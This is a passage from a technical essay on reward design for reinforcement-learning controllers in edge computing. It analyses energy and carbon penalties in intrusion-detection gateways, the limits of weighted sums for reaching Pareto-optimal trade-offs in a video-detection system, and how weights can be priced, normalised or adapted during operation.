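Jamshidi and colleagues measure memory as active memory divided by total memory, so the penalty depends on the hardware. The same program using two gigabytes receives a penalty of 0.5 on a four-gigabyte computer and 0.25 on an eight-gigabyte one.

A linear penalty also fits memory poorly. Raising memory use from 50% to 60% of capacity usually does no harm, while raising it from 95% to 105% can make the system stop a program or move data to much slower storage. The penalty increases by the same amount in both cases, so a controller may give up accuracy to save memory that no other program needs. The controller can also lower measured memory use by unloading a model between frames, but the reward reflects the resulting delay only if the latency term includes the time to reload the model. Some memory use does not depend on the controller's choices. For example, both gateway systems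 keep a store of 50,000 past experiences for training, which takes up space whichever response the controller chooses.

### Dividing by energy

Zhao and colleagues do not subtract energy. Their basic reward adds its inverse:

r = accuracy + λ/E

In the reward term λ/E, E is the energy used for the frame and λ sets the weight on saving energy. Using less energy increases the reward, but the size of the increase depends on how much energy the controller already uses. The slope of λ/E is −λ/E², so halving energy use makes the same small saving increase the reward four times as much.

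| Saving of one joule | Linear penalty, weight c | Inverse energy |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 J to 9 J | c | 0.011λ |
| From 5 J to 4 J | c | 0.05λ |
| From 2 J to 1 J | c | 0.5λ |

Saving the last joule in the table adds 45 times as much reward as saving the first, although both save the same amount of battery charge and electricity. This pushes the controller towards its lowest setting, where further savings add the most reward. Because accuracy has a maximum but λ/E grows without limit as energy approaches zero, a controller that could skip a frame using almost no energy could get more reward from skipping it than from any detection.

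The inverse also rewards uneven energy use. The energy term gives a total of 0.4λ for two frames that use 5 joules each, but about 1.05λ for one frame that uses 1 joule and another that uses 19, even though the second pair uses twice as much energy. A controller that maximised this reward could therefore raise its energy score while using more energy overall. This result is calculated from the formula, and Zhao and colleagues did not report such behaviour.

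Their system has some protection against these extremes because it offers only four resolutions, and the sensor uses energy during exposure even at the lowest, which has one-eighth of the original width and height. On a dataset of YouTube videos, the system scored 41.4% mean average precision, against 41.7% at full resolution, and used about 84% less energy by their model. Larger values of λ generally saved more energy. They did not compare the inverse with a linear penalty, so the results show that the inverse can work with a few well-separated settings, but not that it works better than subtracting energy.

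### Emissions as a second price on energy

The gateway reward penalises energy and carbon separately. In Jamshidi and colleagues' notation, the energy weight is δ, the carbon weight is ζ, and κ is the *carbon intensity* of the grid, the emissions per unit of electricity. If κ stays constant during a step, emissions are

C = κE,

so the two penalties combine into one:

δE + ζC = (δ + ζκ)E.

The carbon term therefore adds no new measurement of what the gateway does. With a constant κ, any two pairs of weights that give the same total δ + ζκ produce the same policy, so an engineer who adjusts δ to save battery and ζ to cut emissions is changing the same total both times.

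AutoDRL-IDS can penalize energy a third time, through a multiplier λ_E that enforces a maximum energy use. The total penalty per joule is then δ + ζκ + λ_E, where λ_E should be zero when energy use is below the limit. There can be good reasons for all three terms, since a battery, the climate and a hardware limit are different concerns, but someone who sets the weights one by one could easily penalize energy more than intended.

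The first version of the paper adds another carbon penalty to the rule that updates the controller's estimates. The penalty is a gradient, with one number for each network parameter, but the rule subtracts it from a single number, an estimated return. This subtraction is undefined as written, so it is unclear what the software did.

### The problem of scale

The carbon term can also be too small to matter. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 0.962 joules in the log correspond to

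0.962 × 400 / 3,600,000 ≈ 0.0001 grams.

The table puts the logged values side by side. The carbon figures are calculated at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

| | Normal operation | Severe attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 0.987 | 0.939 |
| Response time (s) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Share of memory | 0.238 | 0.653 |
| Energy (J) | 0.962 | 138.4 |
| Carbon (g) | 0.0001 | 0.015 |

If every weight were 1, the carbon term would be negligible next to the detection term, while the energy term during an attack would be more than a hundred times the detection term's maximum. Expressing energy in kilowatt-hours would make the energy term negligible too. Equal weights therefore do not give the terms equal importance, and reported weights are hard to interpret without units.

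The usual remedy is to rescale each term before weighting it. *Generalizable Pareto-Optimal Offloading with Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Edge Computing* (2025) multiplies delay and energy by separate scale factors, then applies the weights that express a preference between them. For the gateway, a designer could divide energy and carbon by their respective maximum values. This makes the carbon term large enough to affect the reward, but it also makes the double counting of energy more serious. With equal weights and the grid at its dirtiest, the combined penalty is exactly twice the energy penalty.

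What matters in the end is how much a controller's actions can change each term, not how large the term is.

### Weaker defence on a dirty grid

Carbon-aware computing usually cuts emissions by moving work to another time or place. *CarbonEdge* (2025) distinguishes between delaying jobs until the local grid is cleaner, which suits work that can wait, and sending them to a cleaner region, which can also suit interactive services. A video controller might use a server in a cleaner region if the extra delay is acceptable. A gateway can do neither because it has to inspect traffic where and when it arrives, so its controller can respond to a dirtier grid only by using less energy on defence.

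In this example with invented values, δ is 0.001 per joule and ζ is 50 per gram, which is large enough to make carbon matter. A stronger response uses 20 joules more than a weaker one and raises the detection term by 0.1.

| Grid intensity | Price per joule | Price of the stronger response | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g/kWh | 0.0024 | 0.048 | Stronger |
| 600 g/kWh | 0.0093 | 0.187 | Weaker |

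When carbon intensity rises above 288 grams per kilowatt-hour, the gateway switches to worse protection even though the attack is just as dangerous. At 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, the switch avoids about 3 milligrams of emissions.

*Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (2025) mentions that Britain's grid operator publishes carbon intensity by region. An attacker could use such data to tell when a carbon-sensitive gateway is likely to be least protected.

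Jamshidi and colleagues' controllers probably would not respond to hourly changes in κ, because their state does not include it. They would learn a policy for roughly the average carbon intensity during training, and changes in κ would mostly add noise to the reward. The same software would then learn a weaker defence that uses less energy if it were trained in a region that burns coal rather than one with hydropower. Adding κ to the state would reduce the noise, but it would also allow the hour-by-hour weakening in the example.

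For a security gateway, it seems better to leave live carbon intensity out of the reward and penalize energy use with one fixed weight. The operator can still report emissions afterwards.

### Average and marginal intensity

A designer who wants a carbon term has to choose between two versions of κ. *Average intensity* is the whole grid's emissions divided by the electricity it generates. *Marginal intensity* is the emissions rate of the power plants that would meet a small increase in demand. The two can differ widely. On a windy night, the average might be 100 grams per kilowatt-hour while a gas plant at 400 supplies any extra demand. Saving a kilowatt-hour then avoids 400 grams, but a reward based on average intensity credits the controller with only 100.

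*CATS* (2026), a simulator for scheduling work in data centers, uses marginal intensity because only some plants adjust their output when demand changes. It cites comparisons in which average intensity misled schedulers. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) likewise finds the average suitable for accounting but a poor guide to shifting demand a day ahead, because it ignores transmission limits and the grid's response to large changes in load. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether following the average reduces emissions at all.

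The objections to marginal carbon intensity are mostly practical. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) notes that it can only be estimated, whereas average intensity can be measured. The paper compared two January days a week apart and found that average intensity followed a similar daily pattern, while marginal intensity differed widely. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) calls marginal intensity a poor metric for both carbon accounting and making demand flexible. *Ichnos+* (2026), which presents a tool for estimating the footprint of scientific computing, accepts that marginal intensity is preferable in theory for shifted demand, but recommends whichever signal is most detailed in time and place.

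The choice of carbon signal can matter for large loads. *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* reports an experiment with four carbon signals on a model power grid, in which the signal strongly affected where and when data centers moved their work and how much the system emitted. The choice matters much less for a single gateway, which draws a few watts and cannot move its work. Marginal intensity fits the controller's decision better because it measures what one more joule would emit, but a long-run estimate is probably enough. An hourly figure would mostly add estimation noise to the reward.

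Both figures leave out *embodied emissions*, which come from making the hardware. *Ichnos+* describes these as often significant. The controller's choices barely affect them, but a designer can increase them, for instance by choosing a detection system that needs a larger computer.

### What the penalties did to the gateways

Jamshidi and colleagues penalise energy, memory and carbon in the rewards for both DeepEdgeIDS and AutoDRL-IDS, yet DeepEdgeIDS consumed more energy and produced more emissions. It used about 35% of the processor, against 25% for AutoDRL-IDS. It also used more memory, about 60% against 50%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

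The introduction to the paper's first version says that DeepEdgeIDS performed better "while consuming less CPU power", which contradicts the measurements later in that version. The July 2026 revision says instead that DeepEdgeIDS has a lower delay per decision but needs more computation in total. This is possible because a system can answer each request quickly and still keep its processor busy between requests.

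The penalties may have had little chance to close the gap. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the extra consumption to continuous learning and feature extraction, neither of which the controller can turn off. A penalty can only teach the controller to prefer actions that consume less. To find out whether the penalties worked, one would have to compare the same system trained with and without them.

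The size of the gap is also uncertain. The text gives a gap of 10 percentage points in processor use between the two systems. The first version also reports an analysis of variance, a test that compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them. Its figures imply a gap of about 1.4 points, if the data are in percentage points and the groups are equal in size.

The paper reports a test statistic of 14.6 for energy and 36.5 for carbon, but the two would be equal if every energy reading had been multiplied by the same κ. Either κ varied between runs or the two sets of figures come from different measurements. If κ varied, part of the difference in emissions could be due to when each system ran.

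## What a weighted sum can and cannot select

A weight sets how much gain in one objective makes up for a loss in another. If the score is accuracy minus ω times the delay in seconds, and ω = 5, a slower option must add at least 0.05 of accuracy for every extra ten milliseconds to avoid a lower score.

In some problems, market prices supply the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, each with a market price per kilo, so the value of the output is a sum weighted by those prices. A second of delay at a road camera has no market price, so the designer has to choose ω. That choice determines which combination of accuracy and delay scores highest, but some good combinations do not score highest for any ω.

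### Twenty measured options

Gao and colleagues published enough measurements of their road-traffic system to check this. They give the accuracy and average processing delay for twenty options, made up of four detectors at five resolutions each. Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet are large, Faster R-CNN is smaller, and Faster R-CNN 320 is a lighter version of Faster R-CNN.

The example below uses those figures to score each option as accuracy − ω × delay. It ignores queues and transmission, and at first assumes that the controller uses the same option for every frame. Gao and colleagues did not run their system this way, so the choices are calculated, not observed.

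The most accurate model at full resolution supplied the reference answers, so its accuracy should be 1, but the highest published accuracy is 0.861. The paper does not explain the difference, and the example uses the published figures unchanged.

Six of the twenty options are wasteful. Mask R-CNN at 240P, for instance, takes 74 milliseconds, the same as RetinaNet at 360P, but its accuracy is 0.619, compared with 0.692 for RetinaNet. The other fourteen form the Pareto front, where higher accuracy always takes more time.

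| Detector and resolution | Accuracy | Delay | Highest score when ω is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, 1080P | 0.861 | 171 ms | below 1.32 |
| RetinaNet, 1080P | 0.820 | 147 ms | never |
| Mask R-CNN, 720P | 0.810 | 138 ms | never |
| Mask R-CNN, 480P | 0.781 | 110 ms | 1.32 to 1.75 |
| Mask R-CNN, 360P | 0.746 | 90 ms | 1.75 to 3.38 |
| RetinaNet, 480P | 0.734 | 88 ms | never |
| RetinaNet, 360P | 0.692 | 74 ms | 3.38 to 3.72 |
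| Faster R-CNN, 720P | 0.619 | 65 ms | never |
| Faster R-CNN, 480P | 0.599 | 49 ms | 3.72 to 7.78 |
| Faster R-CNN, 360P | 0.568 | 45 ms | 7.78 to 10.35 |
| Faster R-CNN, 240P | 0.506 | 39 ms | 10.35 to 12.53 |
| Faster R-CNN 320, 480P | 0.383 | 37 ms | never |
| Faster R-CNN 320, 360P | 0.380 | 30 ms | never |
| Faster R-CNN 320, 240P | 0.343 | 26 ms | above 12.53 |

Only eight of the fourteen options ever have the highest score. The choice changes from one option to the next when ω equals the accuracy gained per added second of latency. Going from Mask R-CNN at 480P to 1080P adds 0.0807 of accuracy and 0.061 seconds, or 1.32 of accuracy per second, so the upgrade is worth making when ω is below 1.32.

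The changes are also very uneven. Raising ω from 3.3 to 3.8 lowers accuracy from 0.746 to 0.599 and cuts the delay from 90 to 49 milliseconds, but doubling it from 3.8 to 7.6 changes nothing. Only the narrow band from 3.38 to 3.72, where RetinaNet at 360P scores highest, gives a result in between. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, lists both problems among the practical drawbacks of weighted sums: small changes in the weights can change the policy enormously, and training may never find the balanced solutions.

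### Why no weight selects 720P

Suppose the operator wants an accuracy above 0.80 and, given that, the shortest delay. Mask R-CNN at 720P is the fastest single option that qualifies. To have the highest score, it would have to beat the same detector at the resolutions on either side:

- Compared with 1080P, it gives up 0.0512 of accuracy and saves 0.033 seconds. This is worthwhile only if ω is above 1.55.
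- Compared with 480P, it gains 0.0295 of accuracy and takes 0.028 seconds longer. This is worthwhile only if ω is below 1.05.

No number is both above 1.55 and below 1.05, so no weight selects 720P.

A plot of the options, with delay on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, shows why this happens in general. Options with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope ω, and higher lines mean higher scores. If a line with this slope starts above all the options and moves down, the first option it touches has the highest score. The line in that position is called a supporting line. Because ω sets the slope, a designer who tries every weight also tries every slope.

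On a plot of accuracy against latency, the 720P option falls slightly below the straight line from 480P to 1080P. At 138 milliseconds, that line passes through an accuracy of 0.818, while 720P reaches 0.810. For any weighting of accuracy against latency, another option therefore scores higher than 720P.

Arithmetic also shows that no positive ω makes 720P the best choice. Using 1080P for 40% of frames and 480P for 60% gives an average accuracy of 0.813 and an average delay of 134 milliseconds. Both are better than 720P's, so the mixture scores higher than 720P at every positive ω. The mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of 1080P and 480P, so at least one of them must score as high as the mixture or higher, and therefore beat 720P. The same reasoning rules out any option that a mixture of the others beats on every measure, including when the sum has terms for energy, memory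 or other quantities.

In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) already called it well known that weighted sums reach every part of a Pareto front only when the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents, and they gave a geometrical argument for it. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) made the same point about reinforcement learning. They argued that systems should learn a set of policies that approximates the front, and introduced three test problems with known fronts.

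The missing options do not matter to an operator who gives every second of delay the same weight. 1080P is the better choice at a weight of 1.2, and 480P at 1.4. The missing options do matter to an operator whose preferences cannot be expressed as a constant weight, such as "at least 0.80, then as fast as possible". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* makes the same point with the mine example. The mine's owner may prefer a site with some of each mineral, because it partly satisfies clients with different needs, even though no set of prices makes that site the most valuable.

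Small differences can determine which options no weight selects. If sending a 1080P frame over the network took 16 milliseconds longer than sending a smaller one, 720P would have the highest score for ω between about 1.045 and 1.054. Other options are much further below the line between their neighbours. Faster R-CNN 320 at 480P, for example, is almost 0.10 below it, so no plausible measurement error would make it selectable.

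### Mixing options

The imagined mixture in the proof is also something a controller can do. Using Mask R-CNN at 1080P for 24% of frames and at 480P for the other 76% gives

accuracy: 0.24 × 0.8614 + 0.76 × 0.7807 = 0.800

delay: 0.24 × 171 + 0.76 × 110 = 125 ms.

This meets the operator's target for average accuracy and is 13 milliseconds faster than 720P. An operator who required the full 0.810 could still get it at 132 milliseconds by using 1080P for 37% of frames.

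The averages that a controller can reach by mixing options form a region called the *convex hull*, the shape enclosed by a string pulled tight around the plotted points. Its upper edge runs through the eight options that some weight selects, and straight lines between them fill in the dents. Each of the six missing options lies below that edge, so some mixture is both faster and more accurate on average. Once mixtures count as options, 720P is no longer on the Pareto front, and leaving it out does not worsen the best achievable averages.

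This also holds for policies that act over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves it for discounted returns with finitely many states and actions. There are then finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and the attainable combinations of returns are exactly the mixtures of theirs. These combinations form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat sides, and every policy on its Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights. Conversely, positive weights never make a dominated policy optimal. A weight of zero can, because a wasteful policy may then get the same reward as an otherwise equally good one that is not wasteful.

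In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a similar result for long-run averages, under the added condition that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) also places the front on the boundary of a convex polytope.

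The older warning and the newer theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of policies. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that positive weights cover the whole Pareto front when policies may choose at random, but that otherwise there can be a Pareto-optimal policy that no weights select. According to Hayes and colleagues, a designer who allows random policies can build the entire front from the policies that weighted sums select.

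A controller can mix two policies in several ways. Grand-Clément's proof constructs a policy that behaves like a random choice between two others. If the controller makes that choice once each morning, the expected accuracy is 0.80, but each day the camera runs at either 0.861 or 0.781. Choosing separately for every frame spreads out the 1080P frames. A fixed schedule with 1080P on six frames in every 25 spreads them more evenly and without randomness, but it needs a frame counter in the controller's state. Grand-Clément also warns that random policies can be hard to explain to their users, which is another reason to prefer a schedule.

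When the situation changes from one moment to the next, the controller may need to randomise in only one state. Luo and Pappas show that two policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope differ in a single state, and that a controller can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising there. The right probability is usually not the share that the designer has in mind. If b is the desired share of the first policy, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the fractions of time that the two policies spend in the state where they differ, the controller should follow the first policy there with probability

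α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

Suppose a designer wants results halfway between those of two policies. In this hypothetical example, the first policy spends 10% of its time in the state and the second spends 30%. The formula gives α = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25, so setting α to 0.5 would produce results well away from halfway.

### A tie that the reward cannot break

A weighted sum can reach these mixtures, but no value of ω selects a particular one. At the critical weight of about 1.323, 1080P and 480P both score 0.635, and so does every mixture of them. A controller that uses 1080P for 24% of the frames therefore earns the same reward as one that uses it for none or all of them. At a slightly lower weight the best policy is 1080P throughout, and at a slightly higher one it is 480P throughout.

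Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two options that score 0.2 and 0.8 on one measure and 0.8 and 0.2 on the other. Equal weights make every mixture of the two equally good, and any other weights favour one of the two options. They therefore recommend a non-linear score, which can single out each mixture.

At the tie, a trained controller's choice depends on details unrelated to the operator's target. In a deep Q-network, small errors in the estimated returns determine the choice. Gao and colleagues' controller draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, so it can mix options. Its training also includes a small bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. At a tie between two options, that bonus favours an even split and also gives some probability to options that score slightly lower, such as 720P.

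The network's structure can also limit which mixtures the controller can produce. Gao and colleagues' network has separate probability distributions for the computer, the detector and the resolution. This works for mixing two resolutions of Mask R-CNN, but at the critical weight of 3.72, the tied options are RetinaNet at 360P and Faster R-CNN at 480P. If the controller draws the detector and the resolution independently, with even odds for each, half of its frames will go to the two pairings that are not tied, RetinaNet at 480P and Faster R-CNN at 360P. The calculated average accuracy is then 0.648 at 64 milliseconds, compared with 0.654 for the same delay if the controller mixed only the tied options.

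An operator who wants a particular share therefore has to specify it some other way, such as by setting a limit on average delay.

### Averages and individual frames

Mixing improves averages, but not every frame. Suppose a braking system needs each result within 140 milliseconds. Mask R-CNN at 720P meets this limit on average. The mixture has a lower mean processing time, but the 24% of frames it processes at 1080P take about 171 milliseconds and arrive too late. Any mixture that includes 1080P will miss the limit on some frames. If each option always takes its average time, the mixture's 95th-percentile delay is also about 171 milliseconds, compared with 138 for 720P.

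In this case the designer can remove the two 1080P options that exceed 140 milliseconds, which prevent any value of ω from selecting 720P. The most accurate remaining option is then 720P, which has the highest score whenever ω is below 1.05.

A minimum accuracy for every frame raises the same difficulty, because about three quarters of the frames in the mixture have an expected accuracy of only 0.781. The harm depends on how long targets stay in view. A pedestrian who is visible for several seconds will appear in many high-resolution frames, and the mixture might find distant people sooner than constant 720P would. Someone who steps out from behind a van may be visible for only a few frames before a detection is needed. If the resolution of each frame is chosen independently at random, the chance that ten frames in a row are at 480P is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. An evenly spaced schedule never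 has more than four in a row.

### How a queue changes the effective weight

So far the situation has been the same on every frame, but a real controller's input includes the number of waiting frames. If n frames are waiting on the same computer, each extra second spent on the current frame delays them too, so the total penalty is (n + 1)ω per second, ignoring discounting and frames that have yet to arrive.

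At ω = 1, the table gives these choices:

| Frames waiting | Effective weight | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Mask R-CNN, 1080P |
| 1 | 2 | Mask R-CNN, 360P |
| 3 | 4 | Faster R-CNN, 480P |
| 12 | 13 | Faster R-CNN 320, 240P |

A single fixed weight can thus lead the controller to use different options at different queue lengths, without choosing randomly. If the queue were empty half the time and held one frame the other half, average accuracy would be 0.804. 720P still does not have the highest score at any effective weight, so the gaps between individual options remain. But the gaps in average accuracy and delay become smaller, because there are many more policies. With twenty options and only ten queue lengths, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to assign an option to each length.

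Sudden jumps should also become smaller. Neighbouring corners of the polytope differ in one state, so raising ω past a critical value usually changes the choice in that state alone. The simplified example has only one state, so each switch affects every frame at once. A jump in a real system can still be large if the controller spends most of its time in the state where the choice changes, as it might on a quiet road where the queue is nearly always empty.

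This helps explain why experiments sometimes look better than the theory suggests. In *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) trained one network to follow whichever weights it received as input. They report that it covered the true Pareto front on a standard test problem, in which a submarine trades treasure size against fuel, despite the limits that Vamplew and colleagues described. Their argument for the method assumes a convex front, so the result does not contradict those limits. A better network can find the best policy for each set of weights more reliably without changing which policy is best.

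In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train language models for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They argue that no fixed set of weights can find the best trade-offs, because the relation between a network's parameters and its results is highly non-convex. This is compatible with the theorem that attainable averages are convex, because the theorem covers all possible policies. A network of limited size can represent only some of them, and training may not find the best of those.

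Their experiments do not show which explanation is right. With one training method, adapting the weights during training raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened answers when the starting weights favoured accuracy. When the starting weights were equal, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.832 to 0.825. Adaptive weights can also help by making training more efficient, so a gain from them is weak evidence that fixed weights could not have reached the same result.

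### Dropped frames become cheaper too

Gao and colleagues tested how their full system responds to different weights. They simulated requests by scaling traffic to Wikipedia, so that one computer had a light load, two had moderate loads and one a heavy load. All four computers shared one reward, summed over every frame they handled. During training, the part of the system that estimates returns received the state of every computer, but afterwards each controller used only its own state.

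The tested values of the weight ω were 0.2, 1, 5 and 15, with 5 as the default. As ω rose, the controllers used smaller detectors and lower resolutions, and average accuracy and average delay fell. The controllers also sent fewer frames to other computers, which saved transmission time.

These results confirm the general direction of the trade-off but show little of its shape. In the example without queues, values of 0.2 and 1 both select Mask R-CNN at 1080P, so any difference between them in the real system must come from queues, transmission, dropped frames or imperfect training. The sweep skips over all seven switches, four of which lie between 1 and 5 and three between 5 and 15.

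The share of dropped frames fell as well, so the controllers lost more frames at low weights. Part of the explanation may lie in the reward itself, which is

accuracy − ω × delay, if the frame finishes within a time limit T;

−ω × F, if the system drops it.

F is a constant. Since ω multiplies both lines, it scales the penalties for both delay and dropped frames. A designer who lowers ω to get more accurate detection also reduces the penalty for dropping a frame.

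Gao and colleagues give no value for F, so the figures here assume it is 1 second. At ω = 0.2, moving a frame from Mask R-CNN at 480P to 1080P adds 0.0685 to the reward, after subtracting the penalty for the extra delay. Dropping a frame that would otherwise have finished at 480P lowers the reward by 0.96, which is the accuracy it would have earned plus the drop penalty, minus the small delay penalty it avoids. The upgrade therefore raises the total reward unless it causes more than one drop for every 14 frames upgraded. If only the drop penalty were kept at its ω = 5 level, the limit would be one drop for every 84. These figures are calculated from the formula and ignore delays to other frames.

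Even at a weight of zero, the reward would still discourage drops somewhat, because a dropped frame earns no accuracy. But this counts a lost frame the same as a frame with zero accuracy, and an operator may well consider it worse, particularly if several are lost in a row.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in drops at higher weights to the smaller detectors and lower resolutions, which free up processing capacity. This is surely part of the reason, since faster processing shortens queues whatever the penalty is. However, the drop penalty was also 75 times as high at ω = 15 as at ω = 0.2, and the sweep cannot separate the two effects. Repeating it with ω × F held constant would show how much of the fall came from the higher weight on delay alone.

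The size of F matters at high weights too. If F is smaller than the time limit, the controller can gain by letting a slow frame expire. With a limit of 1 second, F = 0.5 and ω = 5, a frame that finishes in 0.95 seconds with an accuracy of 0.80 scores −3.95, while a dropped frame scores −2.5. Setting F at or above the limit prevents this. A separate weight for dropped frames is cleaner still, because it lets the designer change the penalty for delay without changing the penalty for losing a frame.

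Another comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on the weight. Gao and colleagues trained a version of their system in which the part that estimates returns did not receive the other computers' states. At ω = 5 and 15, this version was more accurate than the full system but had longer delays and dropped more frames, so neither was better on every measure. The full system was still ahead on the weighted reward, by 42.9% and 32.8%. Most operators would probably agree with that ranking because of the dropped frames, but these percentages depend on the chosen weights, as do the system's reported gains over other methods.

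## How weights are chosen and tested

A weighted sum is easy to justify when the operator can price every term in the same currency and wants the lowest average total cost. The weights are then the prices, and options that aren't optimal under any weights don't matter.

### Paying for evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a problem of this form in the 1940s. An inspector examines items from a batch one at a time. After each item, the inspector can accept the batch, reject it, or pay to examine another. In Wald's sequential test, the inspector tracks how much better one explanation fits the results than the other, and stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. The expected cost is

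cost of a miss × chance of a miss
+ cost of a false alarm × chance of a false alarm
+ cost of an observation × average number of observations.

A gateway faces the same choice when it decides whether to trust a new source of traffic. In an invented example, 1% of sources are hostile. Letting a hostile source through costs $500, and blocking a legitimate one costs $5. Each inspection costs $0.10, mostly in delay to the user, and flags 80% of hostile sources but also 20% of legitimate ones. Each flagged result multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each clean result divides them by 4, so the gateway only needs to track the number of flagged results minus the number of clean ones.

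| Rule | Average inspections | Expected cost per source |
|---|---|---|
| Let every source through | 0 | $5.00 |
| Block every source | 0 | $4.95 |
| Inspect once and follow the result | 1 | $2.09 |
| Let through at 3 clean results ahead, block at 6 flagged results ahead | 5.0 | $0.58 |

The last rule works best with these weights. It requires more evidence to block a source because attacks are rare. Even when flagged results outnumber unflagged ones by three, the source is more likely to be legitimate than hostile.

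If training works well, a controller with rewards of −500, −5 and −0.10 for these events, and no discounting, should learn the same rule. People can argue about each number separately, which is an advantage over arbitrary weights. For instance, a network manager who knows nothing about reinforcement learning might know that blocking a customer costs closer to $50.

### What a joule is worth

The same approach gives a small weight for energy. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the $500 lost to one missed attack would buy 2,500 kilowatt-hours, or 9 billion joules. A response that uses 20 joules more is worth choosing if it prevents at least one missed attack in every 450 million uses. Pricing carbon hardly changes this, because at an assumed $100 per tonne and 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, emissions add $0.04 to the price of a kilowatt-hour.

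If electricity, at 5 joules per inspection, were the only penalty for inspecting, the best rule in the example would continue until clean results outnumbered flagged ones by 12 or flagged results outnumbered clean ones by 15. That would take about 20 inspections on average. Delay to users makes it worth stopping sooner.

A designer can also start from the weights and calculate the price they put on a missed attack. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for a missed attack and 0.001 for each joule. A missed attack then counts the same as using 1,000 joules, which cost about $0.00006. Few operators would knowingly accept that price, though 0.001 looks like a cautious weight.

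A small device needs its battery to last until someone recharges it. The price of electricity rarely matters, since a camera battery that holds 20 watt-hours stores less than half a cent's worth. Saving a joule is worth nothing if the battery would have lasted anyway, but a lot if it keeps the camera running for the last hour before a recharge. Heat works similarly, because a processor may have to slow down above a certain temperature but can run slightly below it without much harm. A fixed weight per joule represents these limits poorly. It makes the controller save too much energy on easy days and may still let the battery run out on hard ones.

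Detection can also be hard to price. Governments put money values on preventing road deaths, but a designer would also need to know the chance that a pedestrian missed in one frame leads to a collision. That chance is probably tiny for most frames and large for a few.

### How normalisation sets the weight

Without prices, designers often rescale each term to run from 0 to 1 and then choose weights that seem reasonable. This removes the units but not the exchange rate between the terms. If the designer gives both rescaled terms the same weight, the price of a second of delay is

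ω = (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (longest delay − shortest delay).

In Gao and colleagues' measurements of their road-traffic system, accuracy runs from 0.343 to 0.861 and delay from 26 to 171 milliseconds. Equal weights therefore give ω = 0.518/0.145 = 3.57, which selects RetinaNet at 360P. Now suppose someone adds a detector that takes 600 milliseconds and reaches an accuracy of 0.80. No sensible controller would use it, since Mask R-CNN at 1080P is both faster and more accurate. But the longer range lowers ω to 0.518/0.574 = 0.90, and the best choice becomes Mask R-CNN at 1080P. Adding a useless option has changed the price of a second by a factor of four. (This is a calculation from the published table. Gao and colleagues did not normalise in this way.)

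The range should therefore come from something the operator cares about, such as the longest acceptable delay, and the designer should report it along with the weights. A range taken from recent data is worse because it changes during training. For example, some training code divides each term by its recent standard deviation. If the controller learns to keep delay steady, the standard deviation of delay shrinks, and if it halves, the effective weight on delay doubles.

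### Weights that change during operation

Some systems change their weights on purpose. *TrimMoE* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that spreads a large language model over several edge servers. For each piece of text at each layer, the system can run the layer (possibly on another server), skip it, or stop early. It chooses by searching a few layers ahead instead of using a trained controller, but it scores its options with a familiar weighted sum of delay and lost quality.

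Both terms are normalised. Delay is a fraction of the time the full model would take, and quality loss is a fraction of a fixed budget, by default 2%. The two weights add up to 1. After each period of operation, the system compares the average delay T with the average quality loss D and updates the weights:

new weight on quality = old weight on quality + κ(D − T), kept between 0 and 1

new weight on delay = 1 − new weight on quality.

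The step size κ is a small positive number. The example below assumes κ = 0.1, a starting weight of 0.50 and invented measurements.

| Period | Delay, as a share of the reference | Quality loss, as a share of the budget | New weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The weights stop changing when the two shares are equal, so the starting weights have no lasting effect if the system can reach that balance. If it cannot, one weight keeps rising until it reaches 1. The designer has replaced a choice of weights with a rule that treats 60% of the reference delay as being as bad as 60% of the quality budget, and an operator has no obvious reason to want that. The outcome now depends on the normalising constants, so halving the quality budget changes the balance as well as tightening the limit.

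The score also stops being a stable measure of performance. A delay share of 0.8 with a quality share of 0.2 gives a score of 0.50 at equal weights and 0.68 when the quality weight falls to 0.2, although the system's behavior has not changed. A rise or fall in the score over a week may reflect only a change in the weights.

This would be a bigger problem in a security gateway. A flood of traffic raises delay, which shifts weight from detection to speed, so an attacker could deliberately flood the gateway to make it inspect traffic less carefully. *TrimMoE* has some protection because it enforces the quality budget at every step, whatever the weights are.

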